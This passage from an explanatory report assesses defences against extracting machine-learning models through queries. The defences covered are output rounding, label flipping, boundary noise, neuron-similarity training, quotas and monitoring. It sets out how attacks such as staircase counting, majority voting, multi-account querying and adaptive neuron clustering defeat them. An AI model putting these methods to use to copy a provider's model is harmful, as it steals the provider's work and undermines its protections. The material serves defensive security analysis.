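where N is the number of bits. At 32 bits, the step s is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and rounding changes the average output by about one part in ten billion. The original attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or fewer.

The defence seemed to cost nothing, but Noman and colleagues then designed an attack that takes large steps instead of tiny ones. Along a line through the input space, a rounded output looks like a staircase. The attacker counts how many stairs the output climbs between two points and calculates

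slope ≈ number of stairs · s / distance.

If the output is rounded to steps of s = 0.01 and rises by 64 steps over a distance of 0.32, the slope is about 2. Rounding can change the count by at most one step, so the error in the slope is less than 2%. The attacker widens the interval until it spans at least 64 steps, then queries the midpoint to check that no neuron has switched on or off in between. The rest of the attack resembles the original, since a change in slope still reveals the weights of the neuron that switched.

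This works only if a region in which no neuron switches is wide enough to contain many stairs. With coarser rounding, the stairs become taller and fewer of them fit. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded on each of two networks:

| Bits | Rounding step | 20 inputs, 10 neurons | 40 inputs, 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 2 |
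| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |

The standard for success was low. A run counted as a success if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the target's output. The best copies had errors of around 0.01% at 32 bits and just under 10% at 20 bits. On a larger network, with about 3,300 parameters, the attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and still left an error of 12%. That is about 2,300 queries per parameter, compared with 24 to 30 for the original attack on unrounded single-layer networks. The targets differ, but even where rounding didn't prevent extraction, it evidently greatly increased the number of queries needed and made the copies much less accurate.

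Noman and colleagues conclude that a provider has to round to about 16 bits, which changes the average output by about five parts per million, still a very small change for most purposes. However, the threshold may not hold for other networks. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers, the copy's error was between 11% and 13% at 32, 16 and 8 bits, which is hard to reconcile with their advice that rounding to 8 bits is safe. The label-only attacks on small trained networks also show that no amount of rounding rules out exact extraction in principle, although those attacks took billions of queries.

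A model that computes with fewer digits rounds its outputs, whether or not the provider intends this as a defence. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, point out that an attacker can't restore the missing digits with more precise arithmetic, and cite an error analysis of the problem by Xu, Zhang and Wang (2026).

But low precision did not protect the transformer block that Zheng and colleagues attacked in December 2026. The block had up to 1.05 million parameters and combined attention with a feed-forward network. The attack estimates the block's parts one after another, then adjusts all the parameters together to fit the complete outputs, which corrects errors left over from the earlier steps. The largest errors in the copies' outputs depended on the number format in which the target computed:

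| Target's number format | Relative output error |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.11% |
| 16-bit with fewer significant digits (BF16) | 0.82% |

In both 16-bit formats, the copy's error was only about twice the largest relative error that rounding a single number can cause. At the largest size, the attack took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, but each query returned 256 numbers. The attackers could also feed any numbers into the block and read its full output, which a commercial language model doesn't allow. They tested only one block, and its weights were artificial. The result therefore weakens the case for 16-bit arithmetic alone as a defence, but it doesn't show that commercial models are vulnerable to this attack.

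### Wrong answers on purpose

A provider can also return wrong labels deliberately. Suppose a two-class service flips each label with probability ρ, which is less than one half, and makes a fresh random choice every time. An attacker can then send each query several times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the number of queries grows by a factor of about

8 · ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²,

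where q is the number of queries the attack would take without the noise, and δ is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts.

The denominator comes from the majority's margin. On average, the share of right answers exceeds the share of wrong ones by 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.2 if ρ is 0.4. With r repetitions, chance typically moves this margin by about 1/√r. The attacker can trust the majority only when the margin is larger than this fluctuation, so r has to exceed 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The logarithm arises because all q votes have to be right, and a few more repetitions make each vote much more reliable.

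The formula gives a number of queries that is enough, but an attacker may need far fewer. The counting argument used earlier for labels gives a lower limit. A label that is wrong with probability ρ carries at most

1 + ρ · log₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) · log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The following table compares the two limits for an attack that would take 900 queries without noise, with a 1% chance of failure. The lower limit assumes that each noise-free label carries a full bit.

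| Share of labels flipped | Bits per label, at most | Smallest possible factor | Factor that is always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 143 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 | 365 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 34 | 2,282 |

In experiments by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, flipping 40% of labels raised the number of queries from 900 to 36,546. This 41-fold increase is close to the smallest possible if the copy made from flipped labels was as accurate as the copy made from unflipped ones. At Amazon's price, the cost of extraction rose from $0.09 to $3.65.

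This would badly hurt honest customers, who would get the wrong answer four times out of ten, compared with five out of ten from a coin toss. They could repeat each query and take the majority answer, but they would pay for every repetition. Flipping 10% of labels is less damaging, but an efficient attacker might then need only about twice as many queries as with no flipping.

The provider could instead fix the noise for each input, so that the same input always gets the same answer. The attacker would then learn nothing new by repeating a query. But inputs close to one another usually have the same true label, so the attacker could query several neighbouring inputs and take the most common answer.

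### Noise near the decision boundary

Flipping labels at the same rate everywhere wastes most of the noise on inputs that an efficient attacker never queries. A provider can do better by making the noise depend on the input. Suppose the spam filter picks a new random threshold between 45 and 55 for every message. Messages that score below 45 or above 55 always get the right label, while those near 50 get the wrong one almost half the time. Honest customers get few wrong labels if few of their messages score near the threshold.

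This hurts an attacker who uses a halving search, because the search soon reaches the noisy range, where one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and others that varies the noise with the input. They found it more robust than uniform noise against existing attacks that design their own queries, but it did not stop a passive attack, which learns from ordinary random examples.

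A simple method for linear classifiers shows why. The attacker draws inputs at random from all directions, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. The average points in the direction of the weight vector, because multiplying by −1 reverses the inputs on the negative side so that they point to the positive side too. Wrong labels near the boundary have little effect, because those inputs have only a small component in that direction and errors on the two sides of the boundary balance out.

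The passive attacker needs more queries to achieve this robustness. For 64 inputs that follow a bell curve, averaging takes about 10,000 queries to reach a geometric error of 0.1, at which the copy mislabels about 3% of inputs. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about a million queries, because each tenfold reduction requires 100 times as many. At Amazon's price, the first copy would cost $1 and the second $100. The defence can therefore remove much of the advantage of choosing queries carefully, but a rough copy remains cheap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch" and that providers may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

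### Training neurons to resemble one another

The defences so far change the answers. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented a defence that changes the network instead. It was the first aimed specifically at attacks that recover neurons' weights one at a time. Their method, TrainToDefend, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + λ · (sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over chosen pairs of neurons i and j).

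The penalty shrinks as the neurons in each pair become more alike, and λ sets how much it counts relative to prediction accuracy. The idea was that neurons with similar weights would switch on and off together. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the slope changed by (6, 12) at one neuron's bend and by (2, 2) at the other's. If both neurons switched at the same point, the attacker would see a change of (8, 14), which matches neither neuron's signature.

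Attackers have to recover the first layer before they can attack the next, so a provider can protect the first layer alone. The defence adds no work when the network answers a query, although a strong penalty can make the predictions less accurate. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* showed that the explanation was wrong and that the attack could recover the protected signatures after a small change. Neurons with similar weights still switch at slightly different inputs, so an attacker who takes short enough steps crosses only one activation boundary at a time. The researchers tested about 1.6 million steps around bends in six protected networks. With a step size of 10⁻⁴·⁵ (about 0.00003), none made two first-layer neurons switch. With steps about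 30 times longer, up to 3.4% did, depending on the network.

The old attack had failed at a later stage, when it grouped the signatures measured at different bends. For a network with 784 inputs, it treated two signatures as belonging to the same neuron if as few as ten of their weights agreed. Similar neurons easily passed this test, and a single false match could merge two groups. In a protected network with 64 neurons per layer, false matches involved every neuron in the first layer.

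The new test uses all the weights. Given two measured signatures a and b, the attacker finds the multiple of b that comes closest to a, then calculates how far apart they remain:

distance = ‖a − m · b‖ / ‖a‖, where m = (a · b) / (b · b).

A rule that required three matching weights would merge the signatures (1, 2, 3, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 9). In the new test, the best multiple is 0.62 and the remaining distance is 0.25, while two measurements of the same neuron would differ only by measurement error. The attacker also compares the biases, using the same multiple, to separate neurons whose activation boundaries are parallel.

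With this test, recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, which had 8 to 64 neurons per layer. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers did not copy whole networks, which would also require finding the signs and the later layers. But a provider who protected only the first layer would have no further defence of this kind.

Keeping the architecture secret doesn't help much either, at least for small image classifiers. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only one patch of the image, so all its weights outside that patch are zero. The size of the patch reveals the size of the kernel, and the spacing between patches reveals how far the kernel moves between positions. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, used these patterns to recover the convolutional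 architecture of every network they tested, both from numeric outputs and from labels. One attack on numeric outputs took about 1.5 million queries. About 214,000 of these were enough to reveal the architecture, and the attacker needed those queries to recover the weights anyway.

### Prices and quotas

If the provider can't make the answers useless to an attacker, it can try to make them expensive. At the 2016 prices of Amazon ($0.0001 per prediction), Google (at least $0.0005) and BigML (up to $0.005), extraction would have cost:

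| Target and output | Queries | Amazon | Google's minimum | BigML's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser (softmax), scores | 65 | $0.01 | $0.03 | $0.33 |
| Softmax regression, labels | 26,000 | $2.60 | $13.00 | $130 |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons, labels | 108,200 | $10.82 | $54.10 | $541 |

Raising the price per query doesn't change when copying a model is cheaper than paying for each prediction. Both costs rise in proportion, so an attacker still saves money by copying first whenever they want more predictions than the attack takes queries. Honest customers pay the higher price too. A higher price can deter someone who wants the copy for another reason, such as getting past a spam filter, if the copy costs more than it is worth to them.

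A provider that charges $100 less for training than the training costs has to sell a million predictions at Amazon's price to make up the difference. A customer who copies the model with 65 queries pays less than a cent for them and then stops buying predictions.

Limits on the number of queries slow the attacker down. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Amazon answered a query in about a tenth of a second, so 26,000 queries sent one after another would take about 43 minutes and 108,200 would take about three hours. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, they would take 26 days and 109 days. The attack that uses 65 scores would still finish on the first day. Exact extraction of the four-layer digit network from labels, which takes 5.3 billion queries, would last about 14,500 years.

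Attackers can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. Random queries are easy to divide among accounts, and an attacker can run many halving searches at the same time. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would take about 79 years to send the 28.8 million queries that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators, but 10,000 accounts would take about three days. A quota therefore works only as well as the provider can tell when different accounts belong to the same customer.

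### Watching for suspicious queries

Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, output perturbation and access controls among the protections available to providers. They also warn that comprehensive defences can be expensive to run on a large scale, and that protecting the model can reduce the quality of the service.

Many of the attacks in this report would be easy to recognise. Some send pictures that look like static, or forms with nearly every field blank. Others send long series of nearly identical inputs that close in on a decision boundary. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with rate limits or query checks, because rounding forces the attacker to send many more queries. The combination seems sensible, but they did not test it.

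False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor catches 99% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. For every attacker it catches, it also flags about 100 honest customers. Blocking everyone it flags would lose the provider far more money than most of the extractions described here would cost the attacker.

No monitor that sees only the inputs can tell an attacker from an honest customer if both draw their inputs from the same distribution. Such a monitor will flag the attacker as often as an honest customer who sends the same number of queries. The attacker needs a supply of realistic inputs and cannot design queries freely, but the bound for passive learning still applies, and it guarantees agreement on the kind of inputs that customers send.

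Monitoring can therefore force an attacker to use random queries instead of chosen ones. For a linear classifier with 64 parameters, the rough formulas given earlier imply that the attacker would then need about 20 times as many labels to reach 99% agreement and about 145 times as many to reach 99.9%. Monitoring could stop exact extraction of neural networks, which depends on inputs that no customer would send.

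Restricting queries does almost nothing to protect a linear model that returns precise scores. The equations work with any inputs that aren't redundant, so 106 ordinary census records can reveal the five-class census model as well as 106 invented ones. If a feature never varies in the real records, the attacker can't separate its weight from the bias, but the copy will still predict correctly for records with that same value. The attack also needs so few queries that it fits within almost any quota. To stop it, the provider has to change what each answer contains.
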